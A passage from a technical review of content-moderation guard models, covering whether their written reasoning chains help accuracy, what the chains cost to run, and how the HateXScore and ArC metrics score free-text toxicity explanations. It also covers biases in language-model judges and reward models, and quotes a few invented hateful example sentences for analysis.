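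The paper also notes that deciding early isn't necessarily a fault, since some prompts are clear enough to judge at once. That may be true of much of the data behind Na's results. A single number per text, taken from LeanGuard's internal activity, separates harmful from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.926. When cases are this easy to separate, a chain of reasoning can add little. Na accepts that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

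The models are also small by the standards of 2026, and one with a billion parameters may not be large enough to write reasoning that corrects its initial verdict. Training could matter too. GuardReasoner learned from reasoning written to support a known answer, so it may well have learned to justify a verdict rather than work one out. OpenAI rewarded Safety Reasoner for reaching the right verdict, so what it decides might depend more on the reasoning it writes.

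Na's accuracy result is therefore better supported than the explanation offered for it. For small guard models trained this way and tested on these benchmarks, the reasoning chain adds little or no accuracy. The evidence suggests that the models decide first and write their reasons afterwards, but confirming this would require experiments with edited chains.

### When false alarms must be rare

A service that screens millions of harmless messages may need a much higher threshold for flagging than a model's default. Chegini and colleagues therefore raised the threshold until a guard flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, then measured what share of the harmful texts it still caught.

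| Guard | With a chain | Without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on GuardReasoner's data (Chegini and colleagues) | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B, without special training (Chegini and colleagues) | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| Reasoning guard and LeanGuard (Na) | 10.1% | 44.8% |

The first two rows each compare a model with itself, but the third compares two different kinds of model, so the missing reasoning chain may not explain the whole gap in that row.

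Reasoning before the verdict tends to push a guard model's confidence that a text is harmful toward 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose a guard is allowed to flag at most 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, but after reasoning, it assigns 50 of them a confidence above 0.99. The threshold then has to be above the scores of at least 40 of those 50, so every harmful text with a confidence of 0.98 gets through. A guard that assigns lower confidence to its false alarms can use a lower threshold.

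Reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold by up to 11.1 points for the models with special training. At that threshold, the Llama guard with a reasoning chain caught 76.9% of harmful texts but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. On a forum where one comment in twenty is harmful, only about 21% of the comments it flagged would be harmful. Under the 1% limit, that share would be about 42% with a chain and 68% without one.

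Asking a model to state its confidence as a number didn't solve the problem. QwQ-32B's stated confidence identified only 15.5% of harmful texts with a reasoning chain and 10.0% without one, and on several datasets it identified none. A moderator who reads "95% certain" at the end of an explanation should give that figure less weight than the probability the model assigns to the label.

A stricter prompt helped somewhat. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat when it reasoned first rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. They also averaged the scores obtained with and without reasoning. On a different task, checking answers against source documents, the average usually matched or beat the better of the two.

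In that second task, reasoning clearly helped on questions about COVID-19. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with a reasoning chain and 26.6% without one, again with at most 1% false alarms. Reasoning may help more here than in recognizing a threat because checking an answer against a document involves finding the relevant passage and comparing the two.

### Reasoning without readable words

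A guard could also do extra computation before its verdict without writing it out. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) built one such guard, CoLaGuard, in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. They first trained a Llama model to write GuardReasoner's chains. They then replaced the written steps one at a time with hidden steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of choosing a word. The finished guard takes six hidden steps before giving its labels.

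CoLaGuard scored a macro-F1 of 83.78 at detecting harmful prompts and replies, compared with 83.77 for a GuardReasoner of the same size that had only the first stage of training. CoLaGuard took 342 milliseconds per case, while GuardReasoner took 4,408.

When Sai and colleagues reduced the number of hidden steps, performance fell steadily, to 80.92 with none. This guard therefore seems to benefit from the extra computation, which is some evidence against the view that the decision is already settled at the start. But they had trained it with six steps, so removing them tests it under conditions that differ from its training, much as deleting words does with an ordinary classifier. A guard trained on labels alone might not have needed the steps at all.

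CoLaGuard is less explainable than guards that write out their reasoning, because it leaves a moderator nothing to read. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that hidden reasoning may make biases inherited from the training data harder to detect. The guard performed equally well without written reasoning, which also weakens the case that such reasoning is what makes a guard accurate.

### Where written reasoning has helped

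The best evidence that written reasoning chains help comes from tests on unfamiliar policies. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and tested each version on standard benchmarks and on policies supplied at run time. The table shows average F1.

| Training | Use | Standard benchmarks | Supplied policies |
|---|---|---|---|
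| Labels only | no chain | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full chains | chain | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One-sentence chains | chain | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Half with chains, half without | no chain | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Half with chains, half without | chain | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Full reasoning chains raised F1 by 0.009 on the standard benchmarks and by 0.033 on supplied policies. Nearly all of the gain on supplied policies came from CoSA, one of the two policy tests, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On the other test, which includes rules against giving financial or tax advice, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876.

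CoSA's policies can contradict what a guard model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film script. A guard that answers immediately may apply the definition of harm it learned in training instead of the policy. Writing out how the policy applies before answering may help prevent this.

In the fourth row, a guard trained partly on reasoning chains did better on the standard benchmarks than one trained only on labels (0.847 against 0.832), even when it wrote no chain. Some of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from training on it, and a guard can keep that part without the extra computation of writing a chain. One-sentence chains of about 15 tokens did as well as chains of about 300 tokens on the standard benchmarks, but kept only part of the gain on supplied policies.

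Reasoning helps less consistently in a newer guard from NVIDIA, where Sreedhar and colleagues also worked. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose reasoning an operator can turn on or off. Its average F1 on supplied policies was 0.85 either way. Singh and colleagues report that reasoning does not improve F1 uniformly, so an operator would have to test both modes on its own policy before choosing one. They recommend direct labels for live filtering and written reasoning for audits and policy review.

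Reasoning may also help with policies that have several conditions. The gaming forum's new rule requires a guard to establish that a remark is an insult, that it targets a teammate, and that the teammate has asked for the insults to stop. For such rules, DynaGuard, another guard that reads supplied rules, can be prompted to write a few sentences about each rule before its final "pass" or "fail", according to the prompt reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026). Na also expects reasoning chains to be more useful for multi-step policies and for decisions that require looking something up, but the LeanGuard experiments tested neither.

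A rule-by-rule chain is also easy to check. If it includes the claim that the teammate asked for the insults to stop, a moderator can look for that message. If there is no such message, the justification for the verdict fails, whether or not the chain produced the verdict. SafetyAnalyst's long lists of predicted consequences are much harder to check.

An auditor can use a guard's reasoning chain to check whether a verdict is defensible under the policy, even if the chain is post-hoc. But the chain is poor evidence of why the guard flagged one player and not another. If the guard is stricter with players who write in a certain dialect, its chains may cite the forum's rules every time and never mention the dialect. An auditor would have to test for that by rewriting messages in another dialect without changing their meaning.

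### What the chain costs to run

Published estimates of the cost of a chain range from less than three times that of a plain label to about 150 times.

| Guard that writes a chain | Compared with | Tokens per case | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | the same base model, labels only | 260 and 17 | 36 and 14 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | CoLaGuard 8B | 289 and 13 | 4,408 and 342 ms |
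| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | ResponseGuard 2B | 238 and 0 | 10,120 and 68 ms |

In the first two rows, the same kind of guard writes reasoning chains of similar length on the same type of processor, yet one reported time is more than 120 times as long as the other. Liu and colleagues probably processed many cases at once and divided the total time by the number of cases, while Sai and colleagues seem to have measured how long each case takes. Liu's figure is closer to the computing time a platform pays for, and Sai's is closer to how long a user waits.

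Na's estimate that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computing power than a reasoning guard comes from a formula, not a measurement:

cost ratio ≥ (T + 1) × (size of the reasoning guard / size of LeanGuard)

T is the number of tokens in the chain, and the reasoning guard is about 3.1 times as large as LeanGuard. For a chain of 100 tokens, the formula gives a ratio of more than 300, but it counts another reading of the whole input for every new token. In practice, language models store their earlier results, so a new token takes roughly as much computation as one more token of input. With an input of 300 tokens, the guard would process 400 tokens instead of 300, and the ratio would be about 4. Na's later paper notes that storing results reduces the computation needed for each step.

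A guard that reasons can be slow even when it needs little computation, because it has to write its tokens one after another. The delay matters most when the guard checks a chatbot's reply while the user is reading it. ResponseGuard, the labels-only guard from Na's later paper, can check the text after every sentence, which a guard that takes ten seconds per verdict could not do. It stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before they were complete, and the median stop came 7% of the way through. It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies, which few services would accept, though a higher threshold would presumably reduce that.

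The comparison between ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning chain, because the two have different base models. ResponseGuard had a slightly higher F1 on replies (77.3 against 76.6), while GuardReasoner-VL scored higher on prompts (78.7 against 75.9), mainly because of prompts that consist of images.

Most of the delay can be avoided by generating a reasoning chain only when somebody will use it. If a plain guard checks every text in 68 milliseconds, and a reasoning guard spends 10.12 seconds on the 2% that the first guard flags, the average is about 270 milliseconds per text, and the other 98% take no extra time. OpenAI likewise runs fast classifiers before Safety Reasoner.

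How the operator connects the two guards determines what the reasoning chain can explain. If the second guard makes its own judgment of the text and can overrule the first, its chain comes before the final decision and may have influenced it. If the second guard only writes a reason for the first guard's label, that reason is post hoc by design, and the operator should present it to moderators and users as a justification, not as a record of how the system decided.

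## Scoring written explanations: HateXScore and ArC

A written reason needs its own score, whether the model writes it before or after the label. BLEU and ROUGE-L compare it with a human-written sentence, so they penalize a correct reason that is worded differently. Deletion tests only work on words that appear in the post. Two recent methods, HateXScore and ArC, score free-text explanations without a human reference. HateXScore checks the explanation against the post and the model's behavior, while ArC checks whether the model stays consistent with its own reasons.

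### The four parts of HateXScore

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, ask a language model to explain whether a post is hateful and to finish with a conclusion. They then average four parts, each between 0 and 1:

HateXScore = (conclusion + quotation + group + consistency) / 4

- Conclusion is 1 if the explanation states a verdict, such as "text is hateful", and 0 if it doesn't.
- Quotation measures how much the quoted words matter. Software finds words that the explanation shares with the post, masks them, and compares the model's probability of "hateful" before (p) and after (p′). The value is |p − p′| for a hateful verdict and 1 − |p − p′| for a non-hateful one. It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post.
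- Group is 1 if the explanation names a protected group from a list, which by default comes from the United Nations. For hateful posts, the software also looks for a grammatical link between the group and the hateful content.
- Consistency depends on the other parts. For a hateful verdict, it is 1 if quotation is at least 0.3 and group is 1. For a non-hateful verdict, it is 1 if quotation is below 0.3 and group is 0. Otherwise it is 0.

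For the invented post "All immigrants are vermin, honestly", a model might give the explanation "The word 'vermin' dehumanizes immigrants. The text is hateful." If the model's probability of "hateful" is 0.92 and falls to 0.35 when the software masks "vermin", the quotation component is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. The other three components are each 1, so the score is (1 + 0.57 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.89.

The consistency component makes the score jump at the threshold. If the probability fell only to 0.63, quotation would be 0.29, consistency would be 0, and the score would be 0.57. If it fell to 0.62, the score would be 0.83. Hu and Lee describe consistency as a diagnostic indicator rather than a separate contribution to quality, but it makes up a quarter of the score.

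The quotation formula also ignores the direction of the change. If masking a phrase raises the probability of "hateful" from 0.60 to 0.95, the phrase was making the post look less hateful. The formula still gives the phrase a score of 0.35 as support for a hateful verdict, which is enough to pass the threshold.

### The ceiling for non-hateful verdicts

Under the printed formulas, an explanation of a non-hateful verdict cannot score above 0.75. If it names a group, its consistency score is 0, so its maximum is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4. If it names no group, it gets no points for that part and earns the consistency points only when its quotation score is below 0.3, so its total stays below 0.58.

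The formulas can also rank two explanations in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives "It's nonsense that immigrants are parasites" a probability of 0.10 and correctly calls it non-hateful. Two explanations both mention immigrants, but they quote different words:

| Quoted words | Probability of "hateful" after masking | Quotation | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's nonsense" | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
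| "that" | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The first explanation quotes the words that make the post harmless and gets the lower score.

However, Hu and Lee's published results cannot come from these formulas. In one test, they ran GPT-4o on 1,592 posts from the HASOC dataset, with two solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy of 0.504 and F1 of 0.057 imply that it called only about 30 posts hateful. With nearly all its verdicts non-hateful, its average HateXScore could be at most about 0.76, but they report 0.933. Their software must treat non-hateful verdicts differently, so the ceiling of 0.75 holds only for the formulas as printed. Readers can't check what the software does because the paper does not link to the code.

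The same figures imply that GPT-4o found about 24 of the 807 hateful posts. HateXScore measures how well a model justifies its own verdict, so a model can miss 97% of the hate speech and still score high.

### Results on six datasets

Hu and Lee scored seven language models on six datasets. Two contain mostly explicit hate (HateXplain and HateCheck), two contain more implicit hate (Latent Hatred and HASOC), one is in Chinese (ToxiCN), and one is in Korean (KOLD). The table shows HateXScore and accuracy for three of the models when the prompt included no solved examples.

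| Dataset | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: accuracy | Qwen-7B: score | Qwen-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: score | Mistral-7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.583 | 0.670 |
| HateCheck | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.800 | 0.832 | 0.551 | 0.853 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.829 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.587 | 0.565 | 0.403 |
| HASOC | 0.832 | 0.562 | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.530 | 0.572 |
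| ToxiCN | 0.906 | 0.686 | 0.814 | 0.677 | 0.548 | 0.653 |
| KOLD | 0.942 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.620 | 0.411 | 0.552 |

GPT-4o scored highest on every dataset. Almost every explanation of an English post stated a conclusion, so the conclusion component added 0.25 to nearly every English score and did little to distinguish between the models.

On HateCheck, Mistral was slightly more accurate than Qwen but scored far lower, mainly because its average quotation score was 0.156, compared with Qwen's 0.632. Hu and Lee conclude that Mistral often quotes irrelevant words. But Mistral's probabilities may simply change less than Qwen's no matter which words the software masks, a problem Edin and colleagues found when comparing deletion scores between models. Masking random words of the same length would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

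Larger models did not reliably score higher. On HateXplain, the average quotation score was 0.294 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.447 for the 9-billion model and 0.365 for the 27-billion model. Hu and Lee suggest that larger models memorize more without reasoning more deeply, but these scores don't measure memorization or depth of reasoning.

### What the experts confirmed

To validate the score, Hu and Lee had three experts with moderation experience judge 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, 300 from hateful cases and 300 from non-hateful ones. For each explanation, the experts answered yes or no to whether it quoted words that influenced the prediction and whether it named the right group.

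Hu and Lee measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. The experts' kappa was 0.758 for quotes and 0.731 for groups. Adding the software's answers as a fourth rater raised it to 0.783 and 0.746. The software therefore agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other.

This is good evidence for the group part, because a person can check the group by reading the post. It is weaker evidence for the quotation part because, as with other human ratings of faithfulness, the experts could only judge whether a phrase looked influential. For non-hateful verdicts, they were also supposed to credit quotes that affected the verdict, while the printed formula gives most credit to quotes that did not. The high agreement despite this difference suggests that the experts' ratings and the formula's scores both partly reflected whether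 the explanation contained a relevant quote at all.

The experts also judged each post themselves. Where GPT-4o's verdict differed from the dataset's label, they agreed with GPT-4o in 74.8% of cases if its explanation scored above 0.5, and in 22.7% otherwise. Hu and Lee suggest using such disagreements to find doubtful labels. Their clearest example is the post "hate white people", which one dataset labels non-hateful. They give a perfect 1.0 to an explanation that calls the post hateful, although it quotes the whole post, which should make its quotation score 0.

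But the experts saw the explanations along with the posts, so persuasion may account for some of the 74.8%, as with the relabeling of GuardReasoner's errors.

### High scores for absurd reasons

Hu and Lee also altered some explanations to see whether the score would fall. In one version of the explanation for a post, they replaced the quoted phrase with words that weren't in the post, and in another they removed the name of the group. Each change lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.5.

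Neither change tests the reasoning that connects the quote to the group. For the post about immigrants, the explanation "The word 'vermin' attacks immigrants by calling them wealthy. The text is hateful." would also score 0.89, because it has the same quote, group and conclusion as the sensible version. The printed rule accepts any group on the list, so an explanation that named Buddhists could also earn the group part of the score.

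Training a model to maximize this score might therefore produce worse explanations. The model could learn to repeat nearly the whole post, since masking most of a post usually changes the probability and the formula excludes only a quote of the entire text. It could also add a list of groups. Hu and Lee acknowledge a related weakness, which is that an explanation needs to name only one group when a post attacks several.

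### ArC: an explanation as an argument

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's reasons relate to its verdict. Its method, ArC, first named Human-Aligned Faithfulness, draws on informal logic, a branch of philosophy that evaluates everyday arguments by whether their reasons are acceptable, relevant and sufficient.

ArC applies different standards to explanations of toxic and non-toxic verdicts. Each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient by itself, because one serious fault makes a text toxic whatever else it contains. Each reason for calling a text non-toxic should be necessary, because each rules out a different kind of harm. If an explanation rules out only threats, for example, the text could still be hateful.

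The test has three stages, each in a fresh conversation:

1. The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons, which must be "non-redundant and jointly sufficient".
2. The model sees the text with its full list and says whether it needs any further reason. One prompt asks about reasons based on the text alone, and another asks about outside information.
3. If the model called the text toxic, it sees one of its reasons at a time and says whether it needs more. If it called the text non-toxic, it sees the list with one reason missing and answers the same question.

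### The six metrics

ArC depends on how confident the model is in each reason, which Mothilal and colleagues calculate from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote:

C = p[1]^w[1] × p[2]^w[2] × … × p[n]^w[n]

Here p[i] is the probability the model gave to token i, and w[i] is that token's weight. The weights add up to 1. A separate similarity model measures how much removing each token changes the meaning of the reason, and tokens that change it more get more weight. For a reason with two tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give a confidence of 0.56. With equal weights, it would be 0.67.

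The six metrics combine this confidence with similarity between texts:

| Metric | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support (SoS) | Confidence in each reason (80%) and its similarity to the text (20%) | higher |
| Diversity in support (DiS) | Difference in meaning between pairs of reasons, multiplied by confidence | higher |
| Unused internal information (UII) | Confidence in reasons the model later adds from the text (50%), and their difference from the original ones (50%) | lower |
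| Unused external information (UEI) | The same, for reasons based on outside information | lower |
| Reason sufficiency (RS) | Whether one reason is enough for a toxic verdict | higher |
| Reason necessity (RN) | Whether the model notices that a reason for a non-toxic verdict is missing | higher |

The last two are products, so a low value for any factor lowers the whole score:

RS = v × C(answer) × (1 − N)

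RN = v × C(answer) × M

- v is 1 for the desired answer and lower for others. For RS, it is 0.5 if the model is doubtful and 0.1 if it says that the reason is insufficient.
- C(answer) is the model's confidence in that answer.
- N is high if the model adds further reasons that are confident and different from its other original reasons.
- M is high if the model adds reasons that are confident and similar to the missing one.

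### One comment and its reasons

In one example, a commenter calls a company executive a "bastard" who "should be drawn and quartered" because the commenter's spouse is about to lose a pension. Llama 3.1 8B calls the comment toxic and gives four reasons:

1. The profanity and violent language create an aggressive tone.
2. The comment attacks a named person.
3. The lost pension can evoke frustration, and the tone is critical of the executive.
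4. The phrase about having "lost faith in everything" expresses despair.

This list gets an SoS of 0.74 and a DiS of 0.38, both high for this experiment. Mothilal and colleagues then show the model only its first reason. The model answers that an additional reason is needed, so v is 0.1 and RS cannot exceed 0.1. The actual RS is 0.04, which would result from a confidence of 0.8 and an N of 0.5.

When the model is given only the third reason, its output states that nothing more is needed and adds no reasons. RS is then the model's confidence in the answer, 0.80.

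The scores show an inconsistency, since the model treats one of its reasons as sufficient and another as insufficient. But RS scores sadness about a pension higher than the violent language, which is a much better reason for calling the comment toxic. This happens because RS measures only whether the model stays consistent with what it wrote.

### Results for three Llama models and Ministral

Mothilal and colleagues tested three Llama models and Mistral's Ministral 8B on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. Most of the texts were toxic. The table shows averages over the five datasets.

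| Model | SoS | DiS | UII | UEI | RS | RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The largest model gave the strongest and most varied reasons. The UII and UEI averages include only texts for which a model added reasons, which misleadingly makes the largest model seem to do worst. On HateXplain, Llama 70B added reasons from the text in 67 of 1,004 cases, with an average UII of 0.62. Counting the other cases as 0 would lower its average to 0.04, while Ministral's would stay at 0.50 because it added reasons for all 1,024 texts.

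The smaller models often gave contradictory answers or failed to answer the question. Llama 8B labeled its list of reasons sufficient for about half of the texts, yet added more for most of them. When asked whether they needed outside information, Llama 3B and Ministral often just repeated that the text was toxic.

Ministral's lead on RN doesn't show better reasoning, because the model seems to ask for more reasons whether or not one is missing. When a reason was missing, it asked for more in 44% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset, and its other answers didn't address the question. But it also almost never accepted a single reason as enough for a toxic verdict. Its RN for HateXplain also rests on only two texts.

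Llama 70B's low RS is harder to interpret. It accepted its full list of reasons for 89% to 98% of texts, but accepted single reasons only 8% to 30% of the time. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that it does not understand how individual reasons relate to the verdict. But the first prompt asked for reasons that were non-redundant and jointly sufficient. If each of four reasons were enough by itself, the other three would be redundant, so a model that followed this prompt carefully could reasonably write reasons that only work together.

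Sometimes such reasons are correct. For the sentence about lowering standards to hire more women, one reason might be that the speaker links a hiring decision to lower standards, and another might be that the decision concerns women. Neither reason is enough alone to justify the label. Many hate speech policies also require several elements together, and PLEAD requires a target, a protected characteristic and an attack before it labels a post hateful. ArC's sufficiency rule therefore suits insults and threats better than hate speech.

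### Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness

Neither HateXScore nor ArC fully measures plausibility or faithfulness, and each can miss faults that the other would catch. Take the classifier from the beginning of the report, which had learned to flag posts that open with "we shouldn't". Suppose a language model with the same habit gives the sentence about hiring women a probability of 0.80. Masking "we shouldn't" lowers this to 0.10, while masking other words changes nothing. It could give either of these explanations:

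| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lower our standards" implies that women are less qualified. The text is hateful. | yes | no | 0.50 |
| "We shouldn't" attacks women. The text is hateful. | no | partly | 0.93 |

HateXScore gives the first explanation a low score because the words it quotes had no effect on the verdict. It gives the second a high score, although no moderator would accept it. This ranking is mostly right for faithfulness, but the score depends only on the quoted words, so it doesn't test the claim about qualifications, which is the main reason to read the first explanation. Masking also has the usual flaws of deletion tests.

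The first explanation would probably score higher on ArC. A model can repeatedly state with confidence that the sentence implies women are less qualified, and say in every later conversation that this reason is sufficient, even when "we shouldn't" still determines its verdict. Its argument would then be consistent but unfaithful, and Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but may not be enough.

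ArC is also a weak test of plausibility. It doesn't check whether the verdict is right, and Mothilal and colleagues did not compare its scores with people's judgments. They did check that the metrics respond to deliberate damage. For example, swapping reasons between texts lowered SoS by 17%, but they also halved the model's confidence in the swapped reasons, which lowers SoS by itself.

Because SoS depends mostly on the model's confidence, it may favor predictable wording. A model may assign a lower probability to an unusual but accurate point about a particular joke than to "The text uses harmful language," which fits almost any toxic post. ArC also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial models don't provide.

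### Language models as judges of explanations

A language model can also judge explanations, either by scoring one or by choosing the better of two. Unlike HateXScore's string matching, this method can in principle detect that "vermin" doesn't mean "wealthy". It also doesn't need a reference explanation or access to the model that wrote the explanation.

Much of the evidence for such judges comes from neighboring tasks, and how good they look depends on the measure used. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges for counterspeech, meaning replies to hate speech, mostly report correlations. If people rate four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judge never gives the same rating as people. This matters if a platform accepts only explanations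 rated 4 or higher.

Cohen's kappa avoids this problem by measuring how often two raters give the same answer, corrected for chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used it in a general comparison of 54 language models as judges. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and several models came close, including GPT-4.5 at 0.806 and Llama 3.1 70B at 0.798.

Language model judges did much worse on a task closer to explainable toxicity detection. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had them assess whether rationales extracted from human rights cases supported a classifier's predictions. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and they often disagreed with each other about the same document. The study used only 30 documents, so the exact values are unreliable, but it gives no reason to assume that a judge that does well in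 general comparisons will also judge explanations well.

Language models have been more successful than this at judging toxicity labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a language model's labels matched human ones for 86.4% of machine-written texts. It called 748 texts hateful that people had considered harmless, but made the opposite mistake only 270 times. A model with this tendency might also score explanations too generously when they argue for a hateful label.

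People's ratings of explanations are not a firm standard either. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, the five people who disagreed about the plausibility of the highlights in the joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts also disagreed about how clearly those highlights explained the label. Two gave a score of 4, two gave a 2 and one gave a 1. For another post, all five gave a 4. A judge could match the average on the first post and still disagree with every rater, so evaluators should report how well the raters agree with each other as well as how well the judge agrees with them.

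### Biases about content, length and style

Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, found a bias that matters particularly for hate speech. They studied reward models, which score text according to preferences learned from people and are often used to train chatbots. They had four language models write 370,788 explanations for posts from Sap and colleagues' corpus, with three levels of information:

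1. the post alone;
2. the post and its human label for offensiveness;
3. the post, the label, the targeted group and the stereotype that annotators had written down.

More information should generally help a model explain an offensive post. A human study of a sample supported this on average, though the results varied a lot. But general-purpose reward models gave lower scores to explanations written with more information. Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches reward models to penalize offensive content even when an explanation has to mention it.

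For the sentence about hiring, such a model might score "This remark could make some people uncomfortable" higher than "This remark implies that women are less qualified". The first explanation avoids repeating the stereotype, but the writer can't tell from it what is wrong. A developer who trained a moderation system with this reward model could end up with explanations that are polite but not very informative.

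Vecchi and colleagues' alternative, also named HARM, takes an existing reward model's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and safety and learns new weights for them. One part specializes in offensive posts and another in harmless ones. Training compares pairs of explanations using

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R1 − R2))

where R1 and R2 are the scores of the two explanations. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that the first is better. For offensive posts, the training pairs always treat the explanation written with more information as the better one. Vecchi and colleagues report that HARM ranks explanations better than general reward models and language-model judges do. Some of that advantage is to be expected, because they trained HARM on the assumption that more information makes a better explanation, which their own human study found to be true only on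 average.

Earlier work has found that a response's length, formatting and position can influence language-model judges. These biases would distort comparisons between the systems described in this report, since a guard model may write 300 tokens of reasoning where another system writes one sentence. The longer text may score higher without giving a better reason.

Evaluators can test for this before trusting a judge. They can pad a good explanation with repetition, reverse the order of two explanations, or replace the correct group with another while keeping the style. The first two changes should not affect the judge's preference, and the third should lower the explanation's score. Even a judge that passes these tests has only the post and the explanation as input, so it can assess whether the explanation is plausible, but not whether the stated reason led to the label.
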